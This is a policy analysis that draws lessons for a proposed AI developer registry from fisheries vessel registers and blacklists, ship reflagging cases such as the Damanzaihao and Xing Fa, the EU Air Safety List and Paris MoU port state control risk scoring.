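| | 2016 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2010–15 | 2017–19 |
| Best estimate per year | 306,440 tonnes | 192,186 tonnes |
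| 90 per cent range | 276,546–338,475 tonnes | 183,809–200,884 tonnes |
| Value of the fish | $616 million | $333 million |
| Share from misreporting | 54% | 89% |
| Share from unlicensed fishing | 4% | 5% |

Both studies built their totals from separate estimates for each kind of offence. For unlicensed fishing, for example, the consultants estimated how many days vessels fished without permission and multiplied that by the average catch per day. They chose a lowest, a highest and a most likely value for each uncertain number. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times to produce a spread of possible totals.

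The 90 per cent ranges make the results look more certain than they are, because they reflect only the uncertainty that the consultants put in. Some inputs came from good records, such as observers' reports, but others were largely expert judgement, which the consultants settled at workshops with staff from the agency and its partner organizations. Those staff know the fishery well but have an interest in its reputation.

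The fall of 114,254 tonnes between the studies reveals little about the register. Almost all of it (113,207 tonnes) comes from three changes in what the consultants counted or how they estimated it:

- They used observer data to re-estimate illegal fishing around floating objects that attract tuna, which lowered the figure from 81,338 to 1,405 tonnes.
- New tracking data and vessel declarations reduced the estimate for illegal transfers of fish between vessels from 34,530 to 6,306 tonnes.
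- They dropped landings in unauthorised foreign ports, which had added 5,050 tonnes to the first total.

The estimate for misreporting rose slightly, from 167,341 to 171,548 tonnes. Souter and colleagues attribute the biggest changes to differences in the available information and advise caution about the overall fall.

The level is more encouraging than the trend. The 2021 total was about 6.5 per cent of the 2019 catch in the commission's area. An earlier study estimated that illegal and unreported catches of tuna and similar fish in the Bay of Bengal added 29 to 86 per cent to the reported catch. The methods and fisheries differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Pacific controls do some good.

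### Outsiders and insiders

In all three studies, from 2009, 2016 and 2021, the consultants concluded that licensed vessels were responsible for most IUU fishing in the region. In the 2016 study, they estimated the share at more than 95 per cent, assuming that licensed vessels had caught the illegally transferred fish. FFA's *Regional cooperation reduces illegal, unreported & unregulated tuna fishing in Pacific* (2021), which announced the 2021 results, attributed only 5 per cent of the total to "illegal fishing". In the study, that figure covers only unlicensed fishing, although misreporting by licensed vessels can also break the law.

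The register does seem good at keeping vessels out of places where they have no licence. In the 2021 study, vessels on the register that fished in the wrong country's zone accounted for 795 tonnes, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Aircraft on 12 regional operations covered about 21 million square nautical miles and confirmed no cases of unlicensed fishing. About 70 per cent of the unlicensed catch came from vessels without the commission's authorisation. The evidence of regular incursions was strongest along the western edge of the region, near South-East Asia's fleets.

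The register may not be the only thing discouraging unlicensed fishing. The 2016 study observed that getting a licence in the Pacific was not particularly difficult, especially for longliners, and few operators will risk fishing without a licence if they can easily buy one. Patrols and satellite tracking also discourage unlicensed fishing. Souter and colleagues call the threat of losing access to every member's waters "a very strong deterrent for relatively little cost", but they have no comparable region without a register to test this against.

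Keeping licensed operators honest has been harder. VMS records where a longliner has been, but not how many bigeye tuna it caught. The position data can also fail. During the study period, patrols found several longliners whose transmitters were not reporting or were wired so that the crew could switch them off. Blaha, a fisheries consultant who has worked for the agency, writes that good standing shows a vessel may legally fish, but that it takes inspections and surveillance to find out whether it under-reported on a particular trip.

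Comparing purse seiners with longliners suggests how much those checks matter. Both fleets face the same loss of good standing, but purse seiners accounted for 72 per cent of the IUU volume in 2021, mostly because crews find it hard to estimate the weight and species of the fish in a huge net. Officials can correct those figures because every purse seiner carries an observer, but they usually have less to compare a longliner's logbook with. In the tropical longline fishery, the study estimated unreported catch at 8.7 per cent of the reported catch for bigeye tuna, 31 per cent for marlin, swordfish and their relatives, and 60 per cent for other species.

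A severe penalty may not deter misreporting if the chance of getting caught is low. The 2021 study uses the example of a longliner with $1 million in annual revenue, and it puts the average profit margin in the northern longline fleet at 17.4 per cent. At that margin, the vessel would make a profit of $174,000 a year. Suppose that misreporting its catch would bring in another $10,000 and that getting caught would cost it a full year's profit. If the chance of getting caught were 5 per cent, the expected loss would be only $8,700, so cheating would pay. If the chance were 50 per cent, the expected loss would be $87,000.

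The agency's current strategy focuses on verification, calling for cameras and other electronic monitoring on longliners, more electronic reporting, and routine comparison of logbooks with independent records. Without similar checks, registered AI developers could file false reports even if an AI registry kept unregistered companies from getting chips.

### AI's equivalent of the fishing ground

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, because developers need them and a few governments can cut off the supply. A large national market can give its government similar leverage over companies that earn much of their income there.

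Control over chips gives governments less leverage than control over fishing grounds, because chips last. A vessel that loses good standing for six months loses six months of fishing in members' waters, but a developer that could not buy chips for six months could keep training models with the chips it had. Rented computing is more like a fishing licence, because access can be withdrawn. No country can create an alternative to the western Pacific's fishing grounds, but one might eventually build its own chip industry, so governments cannot count on controlling chips forever.

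The politics would also be harder for AI. The vessels that island governments exclude are mostly from other countries. The fishery also has more than 900 purse seiners and longliners, so the governments can do without any one vessel. The frontier AI companies are few and mainly American, so the US government would have to punish some of its own most valuable companies.

Exclusion also comes too late to undo some kinds of harm in AI. A vessel shut out of the fishery can't catch any more fish there, but an excluded developer keeps the model it has already trained. The most useful Pacific rule for an AI registry may therefore be that a vessel must be sending data before it can register. A cloud provider could likewise refuse to start a large training run until the registry was receiving the cluster's usage records.

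## What happens when a blacklisted ship changes its name, flag or owner?

Withdrawing a vessel's good standing on the Pacific Islands register works only if officials recognize the vessel when it returns. An owner can repaint the name on the hull in a day, register the ship in another country and sell it to a company set up for the purpose. Regional fisheries bodies have been trying to track such ships for more than twenty years. A company trying to escape an AI registry could use much the same methods as these shipowners.

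### Two lists

These bodies manage fishing on the high seas. They typically keep a list of vessels that may fish in their area and a blacklist of vessels that have fished illegally there or helped others to do so. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO) had 1,366 vessels on its authorised list in December 2024, of which 598 were active that year, according to its *Implementation Report* (2026). SPRFMO's 2026 blacklist has one vessel.

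A blacklisting can cut off much more than fishing grounds. Under the rules set out in WCPFC (2021), members of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) must:

- refuse to let a blacklisted vessel fly their flag
- prohibit anyone from chartering it
- stop their own ships from supplying it, fishing with it or exchanging fish with it at sea
- inspect it if it enters their ports, and refuse to let it land fish, refuel or take on supplies
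- ban imports and other trade in its catch of the species that the commission manages.

The commission updates its blacklist once a year. A member must submit evidence at least 70 days before the compliance committee's annual meeting. If it misses that deadline, even by a week, the case will normally wait another year. The committee draws up a provisional list, which the full commission adopts at a later meeting. In the meantime, members must watch vessels on the draft list for changes of name, flag or owner, but they generally may not impose sanctions on a vessel just because it is on that list.

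The flag state can also keep its vessel off the list by showing that it has already adequately punished the owner. *Combating IUU Fishing* (van der Geest, 2014) reviewed the rules of the five tuna bodies and recommended excluding flag states from decisions about their own vessels.

### Flags of convenience

A ship's flag determines which country's law applies on board, which regional bodies the ship can work under and which ports it can visit. Owners can choose among many flags, including flags of convenience from countries that register ships whatever the owner's nationality, often with low fees and few demands. The International Transport Workers' Federation lists 35 such countries, according to *Threats of Longline Fishing to Global Albatross Diversity*.

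A flag state may have little say over the fisheries its ships serve. *Who owns reefer vessels?*, a study of the refrigerated ships that collect fish at sea, found that 189 of the 569 ships flew Panama's flag, but Panama took part directly in the decisions of only 6 of the world's 17 regional fisheries bodies.

### A supply ship with two new owners in a year

The one vessel on the South Pacific blacklist shows how quickly an owner can act. It is a supply ship that refuels fishing vessels at sea, which SPRFMO allows only if both ships are on its authorised list. The ship was on that list as the Xiang Hai, under the flag of Belize, until it lost its Belizean registration in October 2024. SPRFMO (2026) gives its later history:

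| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The ship serves fishing vessels in the South Pacific after its authorisation has ended |
| March 2025 | It becomes the Feng Hai, with a Sierra Leonean flag and a new registered owner, Hongkong Qun Xun Shipping |
| May–July 2025 | It refuels fishing vessels in SPRFMO's area without authorisation |
| 30 September 2025 | Sierra Leone cancels its registration; the owner pays a $5,000 fine |
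| 21 October 2025 | It takes the flag of São Tomé and Príncipe |
| 24 October 2025 | Gold Charm International Enterprise, also of Hong Kong, becomes the registered owner |
| December 2025 | It becomes the Xing Fa |
| 2 March 2026 | SPRFMO puts it on the blacklist |

São Tomé accepted the ship under its flag three weeks after Sierra Leone removed it from its register, and two months before Sierra Leone issued the certificate confirming that the old registration had ended. By the time SPRFMO reached a decision, the ship's name, flag and registered owner had all changed since the offences of the previous summer.

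Hongkong Qun Xun gave the same office address as a company that owned the ship when it was called the Xiang Hai, Unit 3504 in a Hong Kong tower. The two companies may have the same owners, or they may only use the same firm to handle their paperwork. SPRFMO lists the current operator as unknown.

### The Damanzaihao

The factory ship Damanzaihao was far bigger and better known. A Japanese yard built it in 1980 as a 228-metre oil tanker, and a later owner converted it to freeze, process and store fish caught by other vessels. By one estimate, it could have processed 547,000 tonnes a year if it had worked every day. Undercurrent News' *Pacific Andes factory vessel lands on final illegal fishing list* (2015) called it the flagship factory trawler of the seafood group Pacific Andes.

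SPRFMO blacklisted the ship on 6 February 2015. According to SPRFMO (2019), it had spent a long time in the organisation's area without authorisation and had supported five Peruvian trawlers there, which did have authorisation. The ship's registered owner, a Peruvian company called Sustainable Fishing Resources, appealed, but SPRFMO upheld the listing a year later (Saving Seafood, 2016).

A Singapore company, DVS-R, bought the ship in April 2018. It was still on the blacklist, so SPRFMO's members should have refused to help it. The conservation group Oceana (2019) used satellite tracking and SPRFMO's reports to reconstruct what happened next. In July a tanker from the Cook Islands refuelled the ship at sea, and a week later it received services in the Panamanian port of Balboa. Panama said a private company had refuelled it there without the port authorities' permission. In September the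 ship reached the Chinese port of Dalian.

In January 2019 SPRFMO's compliance committee kept the ship on the blacklist and found China, Panama and the Cook Islands in breach of its rules. But by then the ship had obtained the fuel and port services it needed to cross the Pacific.

In February 2019 the ship became the Vladivostok 2000 and took a Moldovan flag, followed by a Russian one in July. It was then authorised to fish for mackerel and sardines in the North Pacific in 2019 and 2020, according to *Vessel Details*, its entry in an online database of blacklisted vessels. SPRFMO kept it on the South Pacific blacklist until 14 February 2020, so for some months it was authorised to fish in the North Pacific while still blacklisted in the South Pacific.

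The North Pacific Fisheries Commission (NPFC) record *VLADIVOSTOK 2000* lists Damanzaihao among the ship's previous names, so the new name did not hide the ship's identity from officials there. Apparently the ship could work in the North Pacific because a South Pacific listing did not bind the commission.

The ship reached a beach in Alang, India, in November 2024, and workers finished breaking it up in January 2026, according to India Shipping News' *Product tanker makes maritime history as the largest fishing vessel broken up*. Since 1980 it had carried eight names and the flags of ten countries. *Vessel Details* dates the last name and flag to July 2025, eight months after the ship reached the beach.

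### How common are these methods?

Researchers at Global Fishing Watch, Duke University and the Stockholm Resilience Centre matched ten years of satellite positions for about 35,000 vessels with more than 40 public registers. *Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* reports that vessels with no visible authorisation, or outside international regulation, did about 17 per cent of high-seas fishing. This figure measures possible offences, because some vessels may have had permits that no public register showed. Reflagging took place in only a few ports, mainly among fleets with many foreign owners. It should therefore be easier to police, since inspectors could concentrate on those ports.

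Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues followed one illegal fishery as enforcement became stricter (*Adapting to Regional Enforcement*, 2010). They collected records of 147 suspected incidents between 1995 and 2009, involving 72 vessels, most of them catching toothfish in the Southern Ocean.

| | 1995–99 | 2000–04 | 2005–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels recorded | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| Share seen more than once | 23% | 27% | 62% |
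| Changes recorded | 1 flag | 5 name and flag changes | 17 names, 9 flags |
| Leading flags | Argentina, Belize | Uruguay, Russia | Togo, Equatorial Guinea |

Better patrols explain some of the increase, but not all of it, because officials can notice a new name only if they see the ship at least twice. The number of vessels they saw more than once rose from about seven in the first period to about 16 in the last, while the number of changes they recorded rose from one to 26.

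The owners also moved their ships to the flags of countries less able to control them. Over the 15 years, the flag states' average score for quality of government fell significantly, and fewer of the vessels flew the flags of members of the Antarctic fisheries commission. But estimated illegal catches fell substantially. Enforcement seems to have driven out many casual offenders, and those who remained were harder to reach.

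Many illegal vessels also have links to tax havens. *Tax havens and global environmental degradation* (Galaz, Crona and colleagues, 2018) found that 4 per cent of all registered fishing vessels had a tax-haven flag at the time, whereas 70 per cent of known illegal vessels had one or had carried one in the past. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers only current flags and the second also includes past ones. A ship that has used ten flags is much more likely to have ever used a tax haven's than one that has kept the same flag.

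*Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) describes repeat offenders as mostly durable legal companies, often registered in tax havens, that own ships through discreet subsidiaries and rely on relatives and business associates. The business that controls a ship may carry on for decades, even if the legal entity on the ship's papers lasts only a few months.

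### Permanent numbers

The best defence against renaming is the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) seven-digit number, which a ship keeps until it is scrapped. The Damanzaihao kept the number 7913622 under all eight of its names, and the Xing Fa has always been 8550740. The July 2026 blacklist of the southern Indian Ocean's fisheries body, SIOFA (2026), lists a ship now called the Asian Warrior under a single IMO number with its 15 previous names.

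An IMO number is useful only if officials know it. The same blacklist includes at least 15 vessels called Fu Hsiang Fa followed by a number, but gives no IMO number for any of them. The North Pacific blacklist, NPFC (2026), includes the Liao Yuan Yu 071, whose owner, operator, flag and IMO number are all unknown. Its crew tried to hide the name when a Japanese patrol ship approached in 2016. If the vessel now has a different name, nobody could identify it from that entry.

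Shipping companies also receive IMO numbers, but these are less helpful against evasion because a new company gets a new number. They are also prone to clerical errors. For example, SPRFMO's entry for the Xing Fa lists the ship's own number, 8550740, as the company number of its previous owner.

### Shared blacklists

A permanent number would have stopped the Vladivostok 2000 in the North Pacific only if the northern body had also enforced the southern blacklist. Many regional bodies now enforce one another's blacklists by cross-listing, which means copying the vessels onto their own lists. SIOFA's list contains one vessel that it added itself and dozens copied from other bodies.

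In December 2021 the EU, Japan, Taiwan, Canada and South Korea proposed that WCPFC do the same. All the other tuna bodies already could, and the sponsors warned that the western Pacific might attract ships banned elsewhere. The plan would have added about 150 vessels automatically unless a member objected in writing, in which case the compliance committee would have examined the case. An earlier EU proposal, in 2019, had not won enough support.

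Cross-listing saves small governments from checking every region's list, but it also spreads mistakes. Under the 2021 proposal, WCPFC's members would not have reviewed the evidence behind a foreign listing, and they would have removed a vessel from their own list only when the original body did. The summary in *Vessel Details* shows the Vladivostok 2000 as still on SIOFA's list, but the table below it shows that SIOFA removed the ship in 2020. That error does little harm because the ship is in a scrapyard, but a wrong entry repeated in a dozen countries could ruin a working company.

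### Proof from the new owner

Some buyers of blacklisted ships are honest, so the rules have to give them a way to get the ship off the list. After a sale, WCPFC treats the ownership as unchanged and keeps the ship on its blacklist until the buyer satisfies the commission that the previous owner no longer has any legal or financial interest in the ship or control over it. The buyer must also show that it has not taken part in illegal fishing.

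Officials trying to prove that a sale was a sham would need documents from companies in several countries. A genuine buyer already has most of them, such as the contract, the bank transfer and the loan agreement. The rule also penalizes the seller somewhat, because a buyer who expects months of argument before the ship can work will pay less for it.

A related rule bars members from authorising any vessel with a history of illegal fishing unless a new owner provides similar proof. But members may also authorise such a vessel if, after considering all the facts, they are satisfied that its illegal fishing has ended. A lenient government could authorise almost any ship on that basis.

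SPRFMO kept the Damanzaihao on its blacklist for nearly two years after the ship was sold in 2018. There seems to be no public count of how often buyers have got ships removed from blacklists, or how often a supposedly new owner turned out to be the old one. A seller can also keep control through a secret agreement with the buyer, and a commission that relies on documents from the buyer may never see it.

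### Ports and deregistration

Ships eventually need ports, where the authorities can physically hold them whatever flag they fly. After the Damanzaihao changed its flag to Belize, the Peruvian government refused to let it leave Chimbote, according to a statement from the campaign group Sea Shepherd carried by Sail-World. The international agreement under which countries deny port services to illegal fishing vessels now has 84 parties.

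The toothfish study suggests that closing ports makes illegal fishing more expensive. Port Louis in Mauritius received 69 per cent of the suspected illegal landings recorded in 1995–99. After Port Louis and Walvis Bay in Namibia closed to known offenders, owners appeared to use ports farther away or transfer fish between ships at sea. Supply ships like the Xing Fa help vessels avoid ports for longer. Le Billon and colleagues report that suspect fishing vessels tend to visit stricter ports after meeting a carrier ship, when they may already have offloaded the illegal fish.

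Deregistration by the flag state is quicker. Fiji Global News reported that Vanuatu's shipping registry recently removed three fishing vessels, the Bao Feng, the Hai Xing 2 and the Bao Win, after Argentina fined them for illegal fishing. The registry now also requires owners to disclose who they are, report incidents within 24 hours and get approval before registering a new fishing vessel. Checks before registration are probably more useful than removals, because they stop a ship before it has benefited from Vanuatu's flag.

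Deregistering a ship, without any other penalty, mostly just moves it to another country's registry. Österblom and colleagues found that the number of illegal vessels under a given flag usually rose for a few years and then fell, presumably as the government removed them, while new flag states took that country's place. A country that deregisters a ship also gives up much of its authority to punish the owner. Sierra Leone collected $5,000 from the owner of the Feng Hai, probably a minor cost for a ship that sells fuel to fishing fleets. According to a 2006 study cited by Le Billon and colleagues, fines at the time would have had to be 24 times as high to make illegal fishing unprofitable, even if officials had caught 20 per cent of offenders.

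### Punishing the fleet

Most of these measures apply to one ship at a time, so a company with several can use its oldest ship for the riskiest work and accept its loss. When officials caught their ships in the late 1990s, toothfish operators abandoned them and bought replacements, because their earnings usually exceeded the cost.

The tuna industry's International Seafood Sustainability Foundation has a stricter rule for its private registers. If one large purse seiner does not comply with a particular conservation measure, the foundation removes all of the owner's large purse seiners from its record of such vessels, according to MRAG Americas' *ISSF ProActive Vessel Register Delisting and Relisting Procedure* (2019). The owner can get them relisted only when the whole fleet complies.

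Le Billon and colleagues report that companies with illegal fishing offences own 5.74 fishing vessels on average. Suppose such a company has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. If it would then lose access for one ship, its expected loss is 5 per cent of a ship's value. If it would lose access for all 5.74, its expected loss is nearly 29 per cent of a ship's value. This assumes that the ships are equally valuable and that the foundation can identify all of them. The procedure does not define "the same business organization", so a company might avoid the fleet-wide penalty by dividing its ships among shell companies.

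Under WCPFC's weaker version, members can nominate an owner's other vessels for the blacklist only if the owner already has three vessels on it or has had at least one there for two years. The commission must then list all the nominated vessels or none. A shared part-owner is enough to link two ships, which makes the test broader than the 50 per cent ownership rule in US export controls. But the commission looks at the owner named in the register, not the beneficial owner, so an operator can avoid the rule by registering each ship to a separate company.

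### What persists when a company changes

An AI registry would have to decide which parts of a business to follow through a sale or reorganization.

| Ship | Closest equivalent in AI | Does it survive a change of company? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Company or product name | No |
| Flag | Country of incorporation | No |
| Registered owner | Legal entity | No |
| Hull and IMO number | Data centre and chip serial numbers | Yes, until someone replaces the hardware |
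| Beneficial owner | People who control the group | Usually, but it is hard to prove |
| No equivalent | Trained model | Yes, and anyone with the files can copy it |

The registry could give every large cluster and every registered model a permanent number and record each new owner under it. It could do the same for each corporate group, so that xAI's record would have continued through its purchase by SpaceX and its change of name. These numbers would work less well than a ship's because models, unlike hulls, can be copied. A developer could move a copy to a new company in another country and leave the numbered original behind. The registry would therefore also need to record the people who control the developer and the senior staff who built the model, since they are harder to replace than a legal entity.

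After a sale, the burden of proof should fall on the buyer, as it does at WCPFC. Officials could ask who paid for the purchase, whether the seller will keep renting the machines and whether the same managers still run them. They should also freeze the company's registration when they open an investigation. Otherwise, an AI company could change its name, country and registered owner before officials have met to discuss the case, as the owner of the Feng Hai did with that ship.

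## What do European controls on airlines, ships and chemicals show?

Fisheries bodies mostly blacklist individual vessels, so an owner can gain time by changing a ship's name, flag or registered owner. European authorities have faced similar moves by foreign airlines, merchant shipowners and chemical makers. They can ban every airline that a country certifies, turn a ship away from ports across the region, and forbid the sale of unregistered chemicals.

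### One airline or a whole country's

Every airline needs an operating certificate from a national aviation authority, which is supposed to check its aircraft, crews and maintenance. An airline from outside the EU also needs a safety authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to fly there commercially. EASA assesses the airline before granting the authorisation and monitors it afterwards. Inspectors also check foreign aircraft at European airports.

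The results help the European Commission decide whom to put on the EU Air Safety List, a public list of airlines that may not fly to, from or over the EU. The legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), which tells the Commission to consider three kinds of evidence:

- serious safety deficiencies at the airline
- the airline's failure to deal with them
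- the home authority's inability or unwillingness to oversee its airlines.

The regulation lets the Commission ban a single airline or every airline certified in the same country. Most bans are of the second kind, according to the June 2026 figures in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

| Group | Airlines banned |
|---|---|
| Certified in 16 countries with inadequate oversight | 126 |
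| Certified in Russia | 22 |
| Individual airlines from other countries | 6 |
| Total | 154 |

The total was still 154 in November, according to KT Press's *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). The Commission listed Air Express Algeria, one of the six individual airlines, after EASA rejected its application for authorisation. The other Algerian airlines can still fly to Europe. AviTrader reported that the Russian bans date from 2022, when the Commission found that airlines were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates but with the Russian authority's permission.

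A country-wide ban largely removes the advantage of setting up a new company. The European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* explains that the ban also covers airlines the list does not name, because the Commission may not know about all of them. If the owners of a banned Congolese airline start another one there under a new name, the new airline cannot fly to Europe either. The US Entity List, with its Affiliates Rule suspended, has no such protection against new subsidiaries.

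### Moving to a lax regulator

An airline that expects trouble at home could seek a certificate from a less demanding authority. If it chooses one of the 16 countries, the existing ban will apply as soon as it is certified there. If it chooses a country with weak oversight that the Commission has not yet banned, but keeps its principal place of business elsewhere, the regulation counts that mismatch against it. The mismatch is only one factor among several and does not lead to an automatic ban, but an airline still cannot safely move its certificate without moving its business.

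An AI registry could use a similar test for companies that register in a country where they have little more than an address. The test would work better for a developer with most of its staff and computing in one place than for one spread over several countries, as Manus was.

A banned airline can still sell tickets to Europe if it uses a wet lease, in which an airline that is not banned supplies the aircraft and crew. The aircraft may carry the banned airline's branding. The EU therefore restricts who operates the flight but lets the banned airline keep some of its European business. A registry could similarly let a suspended AI developer keep serving its customers with a registered developer's model, which might make officials more willing to suspend developers.

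### What happens to good airlines

A country-wide ban also stops airlines that might pass an inspection. Tanzania joined the list in June 2025, and its 34 named airlines include Precision Air and the national carrier, Air Tanzania. An airline's safety depends partly on the authority that supervises it, which the airline cannot replace.

The Commission can exempt individual airlines from a ban on their country's carriers. Two Angolan airlines may fly to Europe despite a ban on the country's others. The Commission banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and later cleared seven of them before the rest, according to International Airport Review's *European Commission removes all airlines from Indonesia from EU Air Safety List*. To get off the list, an airline needs evidence that it has permanently fixed its problems. The Commission may also consider whether the home authority has recertified the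 airline and can now supervise it properly.

According to Europalov's *Luftfartsselskaper underlagt driftsforbud i EU/EØS-området ('sikkerhetslisten') pr. 8.6.2026* (2026), the Commission gives airlines the documents in the case and lets them reply in writing and in person. When the danger is urgent, it can impose a provisional ban without waiting for the normal procedure, but must then bring the case to a committee of national experts within 10 working days. A single member state can close its own airspace to an airline immediately. Fisheries bodies and the US Commerce Department have taken far longer over their blacklists.

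Ticket sellers must also tell passengers which airline will operate a flight, and offer a refund or another route if a ban leads to a cancellation. This is more reliable than expecting passengers to check for themselves. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which half of Europeans knew about the list but only 12 per cent checked it before flying. Only 8 per cent said they would still book with an airline on it, though people do not always do what they tell a survey.

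### Has the list made flying safer?

The Commission says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. This is plausible, since the threat of a national ban gives every airline in a country a reason to press the government for reform. However, the Commission runs the list, and its statement does not separate the effect of a threatened ban from that of technical help, new aircraft or pressure from other regulators.

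The number of banned airlines is a poor measure of safety because it depends on which countries are listed and how many certificates they issue. According to Parltrack, country-wide bans covered at least 228 airlines from 15 countries in November 2009. In June 2026 they covered 126 airlines from 16 countries, but the list of countries had changed.

Kyrgyzstan is a better example of what a ban can do, because its aviation authority acted to get the ban lifted. It suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). The Commission removed the country from the list in June 2026. But Kyrgyz airlines had been on the list since its first edition in 2006, so the ban took 20 years to produce a result that satisfied the Commission, and an AI developer could train many generations of models in that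 time.

### A risk score for ships

Port inspectors examine ships one at a time, but they also consider the records of other ships. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU, began in 1982 as an agreement among 14 European countries to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. It now has 27 members, including Canada, according to Paris MoU (2026). Inspectors check safety, pollution controls and working conditions, and can detain a ship until its owner corrects serious faults.

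Port inspectors cannot inspect every ship on every visit, so they use a risk score to choose ships. The table gives the scoring points in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024). Member states must write the directive into national law by 6 July 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Port State control*.

| Factor | Points |
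|---|---|
| Passenger ship, bulk carrier, or oil, gas or chemical tanker | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag state on the low-performance list | 2 |
| Poor record of the organisation that certified the ship | 1 |
| Poor record of the company that runs the ship | 2 |
| More than six deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | 1 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |
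| More than two environmental deficiencies in one inspection in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high risk, and inspectors must examine it when it calls at a port if it has gone six months without an inspection. The interval is 12 months for a standard-risk ship and 36 months for a low-risk ship.

A ship can reach five points without ever having failed an inspection. For example, a 13-year-old container ship could have two points for its flag, two for its company and one for its age. Inspectors record the company's permanent number, and the database rates the company by comparing its whole fleet's deficiencies and detentions with the regional average. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the database recalculates every ship's score overnight, so a bad inspection of one ship in Rotterdam can raise the scores of the company's other ships the next day.

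The owner could lower the container ship's score by moving it to a different management company. If the new company did not have a poor rating, the score would drop to three points and the interval between inspections would double to a year. But using a new company would not immediately put the ship in the low-risk group, because that requires a high rating for the company as well as a good record for the ship. A ship with no inspection in the past 36 months cannot be low risk either. Inspectors must inspect any ship they cannot find in the database.

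An AI registry could do the same, checking a new developer with no record more often than one that had passed several checks.

### Rating the flag

The Paris MoU currently sorts flag states into white, grey and black lists. The EU directive uses high, medium and low performance instead. The black list contains flags whose ships inspectors detain so often that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. For a flag with N inspections in three years, the limit is:

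Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

Here p is the acceptable detention rate, which the Paris MoU sets at 7 per cent. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so the formula gives a limit of 15 detentions, but they had 44. The formula allows more for chance when a fleet is small. Cameroon's limit is 11 per cent of its inspections, while Liberia's limit of 476 is 7.5 per cent of its 6,319.

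The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report for 2025, lists ten flags on its black list. Their ships were inspected 2,424 times over three years, and 397 inspections, or 16 per cent, led to detention, about four times the overall rate. The flags may not have caused all of the difference, because owners of old and badly maintained ships have reason to choose undemanding flags.

Panama and Liberia are flags of convenience, but both are on the shipping white list, so such a flag does not always indicate a bad ship. Liberia is also one of the 16 countries whose airlines the EU has banned for inadequate oversight. A country's record of regulating one industry can therefore be a poor guide to how it regulates another. An AI registry would need to assess how well a country supervises AI developers, rather than rely on its reputation in banking or data protection.

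The Paris MoU rates only flags with at least 30 inspections in three years, so very small flags go unrated. São Tomé and Príncipe, the latest flag of the blacklisted supply ship Xing Fa, had only three inspections in that time. A ship that moved there from a black-listed flag would presumably no longer get the two points for its flag, until enough other ships had moved there for the Paris MoU to rate São Tomé.

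### Three detentions

A ship that is detained repeatedly loses access to every port in the region. Under the 2024 directive, a ship whose flag is on the low-performance list is refused access after its third detention in 36 months. For ships with other listed flags, the period is 24 months. The refusal begins when the ship leaves the port where it was last detained, and an appeal does not delay the refusal.

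| Reason | Minimum period | Conditions for return |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal | 3 months | Flag state certifies that the ship complies, after a visit on board; classification society does the same where applicable; thorough inspection at the next call |
| Second refusal | 12 months | The same |
| Third refusal | 24 months | The same, plus a high-performing flag, a high-rated company and an EU-recognised certifier; otherwise the refusal becomes permanent |
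| Leaving port in breach of inspectors' conditions, or failing to go to the agreed repair yard | 12 months | As for a first refusal |

After a third refusal of entry, a ship with a poorly rated flag or manager can return to European ports only if its owner changes that flag or manager. The rule encourages owners to move to stricter jurisdictions. An AI registry could likewise require a repeat offender to move its training to a country or data centre with a good inspection record before readmitting it.

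The Paris MoU explains that a ban applies to the individual ship and that a change of company or flag neither cancels nor shortens it, so a buyer has to wait as long as the seller would have. This is stricter than the fisheries rule, which lets an independent buyer apply to have a ship removed from a blacklist, but it is also simpler, because officials do not have to decide whether the sale was genuine.

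The ban's one gap is that it does not cover ports in the ship's own flag state. PortNews' *M/V “VOLZHSKIY 33” with IMO number 8955641 refused access* (2018) mentions this exception in reporting on a Comoros-flagged ship, but the Comoros has no ports in the region. The exception would be much more useful to a ship with a European flag, although a ship in such poor condition might have trouble getting one.

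### Do bad ships improve or leave?

In 2025 Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 of them (4.18 per cent). The Paris MoU refused ships access 19 times, about once for every 36 detentions. Most detained ships correct their faults and sail on without reaching the limit for refusal.

Under the three-detention rule, an owner who runs a moderately bad ship under a bad flag would probably avoid a ban for years. If a ship is inspected every six months and has the average detention rate for black-listed flags, 16 per cent per inspection, a rough calculation puts its chance of three or more detentions in 36 months at about 6 per cent. This assumes that each inspection is independent, which understates the risk for the very worst ships.

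Between 2023 and 2025 there were 45 refusals. Of these, 33 followed multiple detentions, 11 followed a failure to call at the agreed repair yard, and one involved a ship that had left port despite being detained. Ships under black-listed flags accounted for 34 of the 45. The annual report lists 30 first bans, four second and six third, though its columns do not quite match its totals. A sizeable minority of the ships had therefore returned from one ban and then been banned again.

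The Mansour M was an earlier example. Greece banned it in 2011 and Slovenia in 2013. Inspectors detained it again at Rhodes in October 2014, and it left without meeting their conditions, according to Maritime Professional's *Third Strike, Mansour Is Out* (2014). The two bans had evidently not persuaded its operators to maintain it properly.

Evidence on the wider fleet is mixed. According to the preamble to the 2024 directive, ships calling at EU ports became safer over the previous decade. But the Paris MoU reports that the detention rate remains well above its pre-pandemic level, and that it could not trace the rise to a particular kind of fault. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rate does not measure the condition of all ships in the region, and better targeting could raise it even if the ships had not changed.

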